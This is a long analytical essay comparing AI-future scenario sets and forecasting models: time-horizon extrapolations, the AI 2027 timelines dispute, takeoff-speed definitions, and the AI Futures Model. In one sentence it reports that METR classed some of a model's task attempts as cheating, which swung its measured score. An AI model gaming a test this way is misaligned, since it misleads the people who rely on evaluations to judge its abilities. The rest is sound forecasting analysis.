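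Without guidance, a reader who treats every scenario as equally likely would get a 25% chance of accelerating progress from the OECD set, a 20% chance of take-off from the UK set, and a 60% chance of fast progress from CFG's set, where three of the five scenarios are fast. The definitions differ somewhat, but most of the gap comes from how many scenarios of each kind each team wrote.

When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) adapted the GO-Science scenarios, it took high AI capability as given and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, in effect giving the slow trajectory no weight. It reasoned that the strategic question for health was how the country would use advanced AI, not whether advanced AI would exist. If GO-Science had provided even a rough estimate of how likely each trajectory was, DHSC could have checked its decision against it.

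The OECD paper also contains a rough ranking of its four scenarios, but its executive summary leaves the ranking out. When asked what level of AI performance they expected in 2030, the interviewed experts gave answers that matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues. They considered the two outer scenarios possible but didn't expect them. Policymakers could use this ranking, and the paper could have presented it beside the scenarios without inventing any numbers.

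GO-Science says its scenarios overlap, which is a good reason not to put probabilities on the five stories. It is a weaker reason for the three trajectories, which differ only in what AI can do in 2030. An expert panel could estimate the chance of each trajectory, perhaps as a range, if GO-Science first said which trajectories capability levels of 2 and 4 belong to.

Korinek's method is a useful compromise. He says only that he considers each of his scenarios more than 10% likely. If no two can happen together, each must also be less than 80% likely, because the other two take up more than 20%. That range is wide, but it can be enough for a decision. Suppose a precaution costs £100 million and saves £1 billion only if AGI arrives within five years. It breaks even at a probability of 10%, so anyone who accepts Korinek's minimum should buy it. The minimum isn't enough to justify a precaution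 that costs £400 million, which breaks even at 40%. Korinek's figures also rest on one economist's judgement, and his label "baseline" for the 20-year case could lead readers to think he considers it the most likely.

For a government choosing where to spend money, minimums like these seem better than no numbers at all. Officials can use them to see which branches they can't ignore, without anyone having to claim that the chance of take-off is 17% rather than 23%.

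### Which futures are missing?

Korinek's 20-year path is the only branch in the four sets in which AGI arrives in the 2040s, yet many experts expect it then or later. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, the median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming that it arrives this century and using a demanding definition.

Scenario sets that stop at 2030 don't distinguish between long timelines. A future where AGI arrives in 2033 and one where it arrives in 2055 could both look like Progress Slows in 2030. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that some of their experts expected slow progress up to 2030 but thought AI would reach the level of Progress Accelerates in later decades. Those experts would choose the same scenario as someone who expects AI never to reach that level.

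The difference matters for long-term decisions. A person who starts work at 20 in 2026 will be 37 in 2043 and 44 in 2050. If AI gradually takes over human work during those years, governments have several parliamentary terms to change pensions, education and taxes, and workers may have to retrain more than once. A five-year path gives governments time for little more than emergency measures. The business-as-usual scenario doesn't test those policies either, because in Korinek's version people keep finding better jobs.

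Scenario sets also mostly omit a late surge, in which progress levels off for several years until a new method restarts it. GO-Science comes closest in its outlooks to 2040. It says that if progress slows by 2030, transformative AI probably needs a fundamentally new model design, and that developers will keep looking for one. It adds that China could overtake the US during the slowdown, which would matter much more if transformative AI followed. But these points take up only a few sentences at the end of scenarios set in 2030, and GO-Science doesn't date the breakthrough or describe the years after it.

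The plateau in CFG's cybercrime ending lasts only a few months, from late 2026 to mid-2027. During a longer plateau, investors might sell their stakes, governments might close their AI safety teams, and the public might stop paying attention. A scenario with six flat years followed by rapid progress would show whether institutions could rebuild the capacity they had lost in time. It would also test the common planning assumption that a slow start means a gradual transition.

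Scenario sets only partly cover the opposite pattern, in which rapid progress stops at a much higher level. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could keep advancing quickly until 2027 and then plateau, but they don't write a scenario for this. The UK's slow trajectory comes closer because progress starts to slow after 2028, though it doesn't stop.

The AI Futures Project planned further scenarios across its own range of dates, and these could fill some of the gap. But *AI 2040* has a later date than *AI 2027* only because governments agree to hold superintelligence back. During the delay, companies know roughly how to build it, and the US and China have to check that nobody is cheating. If AGI arrived in the 2040s because researchers hadn't worked out how to build it sooner, there would be no agreement to enforce, and nobody in 2035 would know when it would arrive.

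## How is a trend turned into dated branches?

The OECD's branches include task lengths for mid-2030 as well as descriptions. In Progress Stalls, AI can do software tasks that take a person four hours. The length rises to two days in Progress Slows and 24 days in Progress Continues. Hobbs and colleagues calculate these lengths by extending METR's time horizon under a different rule for each branch. They publish the rules in an annex, so readers can redo the calculations and see which assumptions the dates depend on.

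### Four rules for one trend

Every software branch starts from GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 137 minutes and METR's long-run doubling time of seven months. In Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once and then stops growing. In Progress Continues, it keeps doubling every seven months. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates, each takes 10% less time.

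Suppose the next doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor. The doublings then last d, dr, dr² and so on, and the first *n* of them take this many months in total:

T = d(r^n − 1) / (r − 1)

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time and the total is simply n × d. To find how many doublings fit into a given number of months, turn the formula round:

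n = ln(1 + T(r − 1)/d) / ln r

Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, about 57 months before mid-2030. With a doubling time *d* of 7 months, the four branches have roughly 1, 5, 8 and 16 doublings over that period.

| Branch | r | Doublings by mid-2030 | Horizon from the formula | OECD's published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Not applicable | 1 | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
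| Progress Slows | 1.3 | 4.7 | 60 hours | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | 1 | 8.1 | 645 hours | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | 0.9 | 16 | About 150,000 hours | More than 1 month |

In Progress Slows, successive doublings take 7, 9, 12, 15 and 20 months, so the fifth is still under way in mid-2030. In Progress Accelerates, the sixteenth doubling takes about six weeks.

The branches are hard to tell apart early on. Two doublings take 16 months in Progress Slows and 13 months in Progress Accelerates, a gap that METR's wide margins of error could easily hide. By mid-2030, their horizons differ by a factor of about 2,500.

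### What the task lengths mean

The published "24 days" comes from doubling 137 minutes exactly eight times, which gives about 584 hours, and dividing by 24 hours a day. But a time horizon counts hours of human work, so at 40 hours a week, 584 hours is more than 14 weeks. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless describe the branch as covering jobs that take a person roughly a month. A planner who reads "24 days" as eight-hour working days would imagine a task a third as long. The trend reaches that shorter length in mid-2029, about 11 months before it reaches 584 hours.

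The choice of reliability level matters just as much. At 80% reliability, GPT-5's time horizon was 26 minutes, and eight doublings would bring it to 111 hours, or less than three working weeks.

Hobbs and colleagues also give two 50% horizons for GPT-5, 217 minutes in the annex's text and 137 in its table. METR's estimate is around 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so "217" looks like "2h17" with the *h* left out. Only 137 reproduces the published 24 days. Using 217 would have mattered little, because it is about two-thirds of a doubling above 137 and would bring each date on the steady trend forward by less than five months.

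Measurement is a bigger source of error. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-tested 14 models on a larger set of tasks and estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, which is close to the mistaken figure by coincidence. The 95% confidence interval was 117 to 480 minutes, a range of two doublings, or 14 months on the steady trend.

Newer models are even harder to place on a trend. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR's June 2026 estimate for the model was 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classed as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers its test unreliable at the upper figure. These estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, so a writer who restarted a seven-month trend from GPT-5.6 Sol would get dates at least 32 months apart for the same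 milestone, depending on which estimate they used.

### The curve that reaches infinity

The rule for Progress Accelerates has an odd property. Its doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.67, and so on, and even an endless series of them adds up to only 70 months. In general the limit is d/(1 − r). As a function of months *t* since October 2025, the horizon is

H = 137 minutes × (1 − t/70)^(−6.58)

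At *t* = 70, in August 2031, the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. After that the formula gives no meaningful answer.

The date when the curve becomes infinite depends only on *d* and *r*. It would still be August 2031 if GPT-5 had managed tasks of one second instead of 137 minutes.

Little of this is visible in the OECD's scenarios, because the snapshot comes 13 months before the accelerating curve reaches infinity and the extrapolation stops at 43,830 minutes, which is one month of 24-hour days or about 18 working weeks. The accelerating curve passes this cap in about March 2029, and the steady one in about August 2030, just after the snapshot. Readers therefore see "more than 1 month" for the accelerating branch and "24 days" for the steady one, although the formula puts them more than 200-fold apart. Policymakers have to tell the two futures apart by their written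 descriptions.

### When would the fastest branch arrive?

Hobbs and colleagues call their 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and test alternatives. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the world described in Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027. At 3% faster, it could arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration, by 2037.

The three published dates all fit a threshold of about 20 doublings. From October 2025 to 2037 is about 140 months, or 20 doublings of seven months each. Twenty doublings would take 106 months at 3% and 23 months at 30%, which gives August 2034 and September 2027. This threshold is an inference from the dates, and anything from a little over 19 doublings to 21 would fit too.

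Twenty doublings multiply the horizon by about a million. Starting from GPT-5's 50% horizon, that gives tasks of 2.4 million hours, or about 1,200 years of one person's full-time work. Starting from its 80% horizon gives about 230 years. Either way, the dates rely on extending the curve far beyond one month, the point at which Hobbs and colleagues stop trusting the measure.

The threshold may also depend on the 10% figure. At 10%, the curve completes its twentieth doubling in November 2030, so the threshold could be the level that the accelerating branch reaches by the end of the snapshot year. If so, choosing a different acceleration for that branch would also have moved the 2037 date for steady progress.

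The steady trend depends more on the doubling time than on any of this. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR estimated it at about 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Four months is a reasonable round figure for the recent pace. The table shows when the trend reaches the 20-doubling threshold under each assumption, counting from October 2025.

| How much less time each doubling takes | 7-month first doubling | 4-month first doubling |
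|---|---|---|
| No change | June 2037 | June 2032 |
| 3% | August 2034 | Late 2030 |
| 10% | November 2030 | September 2028 |
| 30% | September 2027 | November 2026 |

At least one of the inputs behind the November 2026 date is too fast, since even METR's most generous estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is only about seven doublings above GPT-5.

Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four brings the steady trend's date forward by five years, without any acceleration. It also changes what the branch names mean. With a four-month first doubling, Progress Slows would reach a horizon of about 185 hours by mid-2030, which is more than a month of full-time work and three times the horizon under the original rule.

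The four-month figure may not last, though. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that the pace will probably ease in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, in which AI systems improve through trial and error, will by then take up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Hobbs and colleagues cite a similar estimate, that the computing power used to train reasoning was growing tenfold a year and could reach the limit of total training capacity in 2026. They also expect power supply to begin restricting the growth of training around 2030, so the dates of 2034 and 2037 assume that the trend continues through several years of tighter supply.

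Some of the apparent speed-up comes from METR's choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old set and 131 days with the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models such as GPT-4 and raised them for newer ones, which made the trend line steeper.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*'s curve

*AI 2027*'s timelines model also used a curve that reaches infinity. The model extended METR's 80% horizon until it reached a threshold for the superhuman coder. Lifland gave a 45% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The model attracted more scrutiny because the scenario was so widely read, and in June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique.

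Much of the critique concerned the shape of this curve. The first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon became infinite 45 months after the start, whatever the starting horizon. As titotal pointed out, the model could begin with AI that managed only nanosecond-long tasks and still produce superhuman coders before the end of 2029. The 10% had no uncertainty range, even though it was among the most influential numbers in the model.

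The accelerating curve also made the choice of threshold much less important. Lifland set his at a horizon of ten years, to allow for the gap between METR's tidy tasks and real work, while a co-forecaster chose a month and a half. At 2,000 working hours a year, these thresholds are about 16 and 10 doublings above the model's 15-minute starting point. With steady doublings of 4.5 months, the higher threshold would take 28 months longer to reach. With the accelerating curve, it takes less than eight months longer.

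Past data can't settle which shape is right. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's measurements, and both matched closely. By 2030, one had become infinite, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. In METR's comparison, a plain exponential fitted models released from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, another curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date. But most of the models behind the recent speed-up came out after that period. METR also sees no sign of growth levelling off, and notes that a curve that will eventually flatten looks exponential in its early stages. The data therefore don't support a coming slowdown any more than they support an infinite horizon.

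In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and that its original reasoning was underdeveloped, but it stood by the superexponential curve and now thinks 45% was too low. It argues that AI far more capable than people would beat them at tasks of every length, and so would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doublings never reach infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. The argument depends on defining task length by how long people take. If length meant the number of steps in a task, there could always be tasks too hard for the AI.

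*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* also argues that longer tasks depend more on planning, breaking a job into parts and noticing mistakes, which are skills that carry over from one long task to another. On this view, doubling task length from 1,000 to 2,000 years should depend more on these general skills than doubling it from one minute to two. titotal was sceptical that longer tasks get easier for AI in this way, because there are far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones.

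Both of the project's arguments are strongest for very long tasks and, even if right, don't show that the acceleration has already begun. Suppose the OECD's trend keeps its seven-month pace for six more doublings, until AI can do tasks that take about a working month, and only then starts to speed up by 10% per doubling. The 20-doubling threshold then arrives in October 2033, about three years later than if the acceleration had started in 2025. Scenario writers could accept the argument for eventual acceleration and still put it in the 2030s.

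The project's claim is also about growth relative to "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, while Hobbs and colleagues apply their 10% to calendar time. If the supply of chips or electricity slowed, the horizon could grow faster than exponentially with compute and still grow slowly from year to year.

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past, a test called backcasting. It implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at only about 60% of its 2024 speed, which contradicted the forecasters' own view of how much AI tools had helped. The AI Futures Project traced most of the mismatch to a bug in the code. Fixing it moved the median date for the superhuman coder back by nine months. Together with other corrections, many of them prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, the fixes moved Lifland's median in this version of the model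 from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The same test works on the OECD's rules. On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, which was released 29 months later. The steady seven-month rule implies a gap of about 33 months and the accelerating rule implies 45, so the steady rule fits better. But on the newer tasks, which have a four-month doubling time, the steady rule implies 24 months and the accelerating rule 35, and the actual gap is about halfway between them.

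titotal's broader objection was that people shouldn't make major decisions based on models with so little empirical support, and should look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project agreed about robust plans but argued that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. Refusing to estimate when AGI will arrive doesn't remove the question, because enrolling without considering it amounts to assuming that AGI is far away.

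That is a good argument for having a model, but not for any particular curve in it. The blog post *The practical value of flawed models* also defends imperfect forecasts, and its writer describes experimenting with the *AI 2027* code and setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero.

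## Can the arrival date and the speed afterwards be varied separately?

Scenario writers can choose the arrival date and the takeoff speed separately, although the OECD's accelerating curve fixes them together. Pairing an early or late arrival with a fast or slow takeoff gives four combinations. In the invented examples below, the present is October 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in January 2028 or January 2036, and superintelligence follows six months or five years later.

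| Combination | Time before the Automated Coder | Time from there to superintelligence | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, fast | 15 months | 6 months | Mid-2028 |
| Early, slow | 15 months | 5 years | Early 2033 |
| Late, fast | About 9 years | 6 months | Mid-2036 |
| Late, slow | About 9 years | 5 years | Early 2041 |

The combinations differ in what governments have time to do. The EU took more than three years to turn the proposal for its AI Act into law. In the early, slow case, it could watch AI automate coding, draft a law in response and still pass it before superintelligence arrived. In the late, fast case, it would have about nine years to prepare, but it would have to legislate for systems nobody had seen, because six months is too short to react. In the early, fast case, it would not have time to pass a law either in advance or in response.

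Time after the milestone also helps safety researchers. *Continuous doesn't mean slow* argues that a slow final transition would let people use very capable AI to help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A year after the milestone may therefore be more useful than a year before it. But some preparations, such as training inspectors or securing data centres against theft, take years and don't depend on seeing the AI first, so a late arrival helps even if takeoff is fast.

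### What counts as a fast takeoff?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, his slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. Takeoffs of six months and five years are both moderate, so his scale doesn't distinguish between the cases that today's scenario writers care about.

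In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual rate of around 3%, so even a slow takeoff would transform the economy. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a weaker version of a powerful AI system is easier to build than the full version and would have almost as much impact, so the world would be changing quickly before the most powerful systems arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

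Christiano's test partly ties the speed to the date. Suppose the world economy grows 3% in 2026 and first doubles within a single year in 2030. The takeoff would count as slow only if output also doubled over the four years from 2026 to 2029, which would require growth of about 25% in each of the last three. A very early takeoff therefore almost has to be fast under this definition. The test also depends on how quickly AI affects the economy, and a company could develop superintelligence in its data centres before world output had grown much.

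In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He started the measurement below human level because he thought the main disagreement was about how long AI would be hugely important but still less capable than people. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives his central forecast as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The AI Futures Project measures the time between its own milestones, usually from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

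These definitions give different takeoff lengths for the same course of events. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2028, all coding in January 2030 and every cognitive task at human level in January 2031, and becomes superintelligent in January 2032. Takeoff lasts three years on Davidson's definition, two on the AI Futures Project's and one on Bostrom's. Christiano's test can't be applied without figures for world output.

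People easily confuse a slow takeoff with a late arrival, so some writers prefer other words. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* suggests "smooth" and "sharp", among other terms, and *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* suggests "gradual" and "sudden".

### Two distances and a speed

Davidson treats takeoff time as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute needed to go from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them, and his best guess was 10,000-fold. The speed is how fast effective compute grows. The arrival date is calculated the same way, using the distance from today's AI to the 20% point. Apart from Davidson's 10,000, the numbers in this table are invented.

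| Increase needed to reach 20% of tasks | Further increase needed to reach 100% | Growth per year | Years to 20% | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 10-fold | 2 | 4 |
| 100-million-fold | 10,000-fold | 10-fold | 8 | 4 |
| 100-fold | 100-fold | 10-fold | 2 | 2 |
| 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 100-fold | 1 | 2 |

If today's AI is much further from the 20% point, arrival moves from two years away to eight years away, but takeoff still lasts four years. A narrower gap between 20% and 100% shortens takeoff without changing the arrival date. Faster growth in effective compute brings arrival forward and shortens takeoff.

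A scenario writer can vary the distance to arrival and the distance covered afterwards separately, but the growth rate affects both the arrival date and the speed of takeoff. Davidson's 10,000-fold increase over three years implies growth of more than 20-fold a year. The growth rate also depends on AI, because algorithms improve faster when AI does more of the research. Forecasters have to model this feedback to find out how far arrival and takeoff move together.

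### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model, which the project released in December 2025, simulates a leading AI company. Its main outside inputs are projections of the company's computing power and human workforce. The rest is a loop:

1. The company divides its computing power in fixed shares between training AI, running experiments and running AI coders.
2. Its training compute multiplied by its software efficiency gives its effective compute, which determines how capable its AI is.
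3. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of the coding, so the company writes code for its experiments faster.
4. Coding speed and computing power together determine how many experiments the company gets through. Multiplying this by research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) gives its research effort.
5. Research effort raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the loop repeats.

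Three factors slow the loop. Experiments need computing power, so faster coding helps less and less. Coders working in parallel get in each other's way, so quadrupling their number only about doubles the speed of the work. Each improvement in software makes the next one harder to find.

The December version estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive by extending METR's time horizon and estimating how much effective compute coding automation will need. One input sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing it can move the arrival date from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa.

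After the Automated Coder, research taste matters most. The company already has as much coding as it can use, so further gains come mainly from choosing better experiments. Let *m* be the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles once, and let β measure how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With computing power and coding held fixed, each doubling of research speed takes *b* times as long as the one before:

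b = 2^(β/m − 1)

In the project's median case, β is about 0.315 and *m* about 0.248. After each doubling of software efficiency, the company needs 24% more research effort to keep improving at the same rate, but the AI's taste rises by only 19%. That makes *b* about 1.2, so each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last.

If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 45 months. With *b* at 0.7, roughly the value in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, they would take about 17 months, and even an endless series would take 20 months. The AI Futures Project found that successive doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations, and that 17% were at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*. The simulations also include growth in computing power, so their takeoffs are faster than these sums suggest. The takeoffs range from a few months between full research automation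 and superintelligence to cases where progress stalls until the company gets more computing power.

### What the forecasts give

Lifland published the results for his own choice of inputs, along with his overall view after allowing for things the model leaves out.

| | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for the Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
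| Median time from there to superintelligence | About 5 years | About 2 years |
| Chance that it takes less than a year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance that it takes less than three years | 43% | 60% |

He moved the two results in opposite directions. He made the arrival later because the model might contain mistakes and because a shortage of data could slow progress. He made the takeoff faster partly because the model leaves out AI's potential to speed up the design and production of chips, which might matter even within a year. His distribution also has a long tail of slow takeoffs, and he told AXRP that his 80th percentile was about ten years.

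Kokotajlo's median estimate for takeoff was about a year and a half, and his median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 until the project's April 2026 update. He trusts the model less on takeoff than on arrival, because few people have studied takeoff. He also expected little evidence about takeoff to appear during 2026.

These medians can mislead a scenario writer who subtracts one from another. Lifland gave AXRP a median of 2032 for the Automated Coder and about 2036 for superintelligence. That looks like a four-year takeoff, but his median takeoff is two years. Five invented futures, all equally likely, give the same three medians:

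| Future | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2029 | 1 |
| B | 2030 | 2032 | 2 |
| C | 2032 | 2040 | 8 |
| D | 2034 | 2036 | 2 |
| E | 2045 | 2055 | 10 |
| **Median** | **2032** | **2036** | **2** |

Future C has the median date for coding automation, and future D has the median date for superintelligence. A scenario that used both dates would have a takeoff twice as long as the forecaster's median takeoff.

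Kwa regards his own model as a forecast of when AI automates research, not of what follows, because it doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and the share of AI research that AI automates approaches 100% but never reaches it. If AI can do a fraction *f* of the work, research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. Kwa assumed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. His median date for *f* reaching 99%, which would give a 100-fold speed-up, is in 2032.

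Even so, his arrival date limits which takeoffs a writer can combine with it. In most of his simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. A writer who took the date from this model and then had AI improve slowly for a decade would have to explain why the extra research led to so little progress.

### The changes of August 2026

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed how its model handles training. Earlier versions applied each software improvement immediately, but a company usually has to train a new AI model to benefit from a better algorithm. The new version simulates the leading AI model's training run, which slows takeoff somewhat and makes very fast takeoffs less likely. For example, if the path to superintelligence needs four new models in succession and each takes six weeks to train, takeoff lasts at least 24 weeks, however good the research is. This minimum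 makes little difference to a takeoff that would last five years anyway.

The project also now estimates the arrival of the Automated Coder mostly from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and gives less weight to time horizons and revenue. In a simplified version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that the excess doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. If today's uplift were only 1.04, which he considers roughly the lower bound, it would take about 44 months.

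The training change mainly affects the speed of takeoff, while the uplift method mainly affects the arrival date. The project could revise the two separately because they belong to different parts of the model. It also clarified that its forecasts assume AI companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowdown could change either the date or the speed without contradicting the model.

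### Does an early arrival mean a fast takeoff?

In the AI Futures Model, early arrivals tend to come with fast takeoffs. Takeoff is more aggressive than in *AI 2027* in 35% of simulations where a superhuman coder (a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder) arrives in 2027, compared with 17% of all simulations. Multiplying the chance of a 2027 arrival by the overall chance of such a takeoff would therefore understate how often they occur together by about half.

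Some of this link comes from the feedback loop, since AI that helps a lot with research speeds up progress both before and after coding automation. But the forecasters also assumed that AI's coding ability and research taste improve at related rates, so the 35% partly reflects their own judgement. The other 65% of early arrivals don't have such aggressive dynamics.

The difficulty of building advanced AI could produce the same pattern. If AI needs only a little more capability to transform research, advanced AI could arrive soon and take off before the economy has had time to absorb weaker systems. If every improvement is hard to achieve, advanced AI arrives late and progress afterwards is slow. *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* instead compares a gradual takeoff with a fast one when the difficulty is the same in both. In the gradual takeoff, weaker AI systems are useful earlier,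 so they bring in money and speed up research, and advanced AI arrives sooner. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff could still expect it to come late if they also think advanced AI is very difficult to build.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave another reason in 2023 to expect slower progress after an early arrival. He argued that a short wait followed by a slow takeoff was the safest combination, partly because there would be less spare computing power, or "compute overhang". As in the shifted version of *AI 2027*, a company that automates research later can run more copies of its AI from the start. At the growth rates METR uses (2.6-fold a year until 2029 and about twofold a year in the early 2030s), a company that automates research in early 2032 would have roughly 20 times as much computing power as one that does so in early 2028.

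Kokotajlo has a similar doubt about his own project's model. He suspects that takeoff after a long wait could be extremely fast, because many chips would have accumulated and the first methods to reach the milestone might use them inefficiently, leaving plenty of room for improvement. But Lifland expects growth in computing power and staff to slow a lot in the 2030s. If so, a company that automated coding in 2035 might have a huge stock of chips but add to it slowly.

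Much depends on why AI is late, as these four explanations show.

| Why the Automated Coder arrives late | Likely effect on takeoff |
|---|---|
| It needs much more computing power than expected | Slower, because the company is already using most of its chips |
| Researchers lack an important idea for years while companies keep buying chips | Faster, because they have spare chips when they find it |
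| Chip production or power supply grows slowly | Slower, because the same shortage continues afterwards |
| Governments restrict AI training but not chip production | Faster, if the restrictions end suddenly |

A scenario writer should choose one of these explanations before choosing a takeoff speed. Altman's argument for moving early applies mainly when spare chips would otherwise accumulate. It also assumes that companies can influence takeoff speed, whereas critics think the technology mostly determines it.

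### Which combinations go missing?

Korinek uses one number, five or 20 years, to set both the arrival date and the speed of progress towards it, so the two can't vary separately. Hobbs and colleagues nearly do the same in their accelerating branch. CFG ties fast progress to automated AI research, so it has no scenario in which AI automates research early but improves slowly afterwards.

The early, slow combination does appear elsewhere. GO-Science's Trajectory 2 has heavily automated AI research without a take-off, and in *AI 2040* governments agree to delay superintelligence. None of these sets has a full scenario for the late, fast combination, which would include a late surge, because a single choice between "fast" and "slow" pairs late arrival with slow progress afterwards.

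Writers have practical reasons for leaving it out, since each extra scenario takes work to write and time to read. If early arrivals usually brought fast takeoffs, a set with room for only two scenarios could reasonably pair early with fast and late with slow. But the link between early arrival and fast takeoff in the AI Futures Model is only moderate, and it is weak evidence about late arrivals if Kokotajlo is right about spare chips.

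Leaving out the mixed cases can also hide differences between policies. Suppose a government is considering two plans. Under the first, it starts training AI inspectors now and finishes in five years, before superintelligence if all goes well. Under the second, it waits for AI to automate coding and then takes a year to pass a law. With the invented dates from the start of this section, the plans give these results:

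| Combination | Train inspectors now | Wait, then pass a law |
|---|---|---|
| Early, fast | Too late | Too late |
| Early, slow | In time | In time |
| Late, fast | In time | Too late |
| Late, slow | In time | In time |

A government that tested the plans only against the early, fast case and the late, slow case would get the same results for both plans. It would also need to test the late, fast case to discover that waiting is riskier.

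## Why do some scenarios fix the arrival date in advance?

Suppose that in one scenario AI reaches a milestone in 2027, governments have no treaty about it, and the story ends badly. In another, AI reaches the milestone in 2040, governments have a treaty, and the story ends well. A reader can't tell whether the treaty or the extra 13 years made the difference. Fixing the date at 2027 in both scenarios would rule out the extra years as the reason.

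Some writers assume an arrival date, or a level of capability, and hold it constant while they vary something else, such as how governments respond or whether AI has the goals its developers intended. Economists do much the same when they forecast wages or growth for an assumed speed of AI progress. People who disagree about when AI will arrive can also work on such a scenario together without settling that question first.

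### Nearcasting

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, named one form of this method "nearcasting", after nowcasting, in which analysts estimate who would win an election held today. He wanted to work out what people should do about transformative AI, meaning AI that could greatly speed up science and technology. That was hard to answer for something that might be decades away, because many actions that would help in one future would do harm in another. Karnofsky therefore assumed that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's and answered the question for that case.

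His nearcast is about an invented company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its AI by trial and error, with people approving or rejecting the results. AI has many new commercial uses, but the economy isn't yet growing by more than 30% a year. Magma can also spend an extra 6 to 24 months on safety without a competitor releasing a similar but less safe system. With all of this fixed, the open questions are how Magma should make its AI safe, when it should start using it, and what for. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, by other researchers, starts from the same company, timeline and room for delay, but deals only with how Magma could align its AI.

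Karnofsky chose the near future partly because it is the easiest to picture in detail. He also argued that thinking ahead is worth more if AI arrives soon, because people will have little time to react. But if early arrival has a 20% chance and late arrival an 80% chance, an hour of planning for early arrival is the better use of time only if it would do more than four times as much good when needed as an hour of planning for late arrival.

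He also hoped people would repeat the exercise every few years, asking what to do if transformative AI were about to arrive, to see which of their answers change. Some readers thought the name implied too much, because nearcasters can't check their results until transformative AI arrives, while people who nowcast elections or the weather can check theirs soon.

### A contest set in 2045

Also in 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, offered up to $100,000 in prizes for stories about a good future with AI. Its *Worldbuilding competition* set every story in 2045 and required AGI to have existed for at least five years, so AGI had to arrive by 2040, but entrants could choose any earlier date.

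The rules also fixed much of the outcome. The US, the EU and China had to have kept an uneasy balance of power, and the world couldn't be dystopian or have gone through major wars or global catastrophes. The 144 teams could choose how the world reached that outcome. Each team had to submit a timeline with two events and one figure for each year from 2022 to 2045, and two accounts of a day in someone's life.

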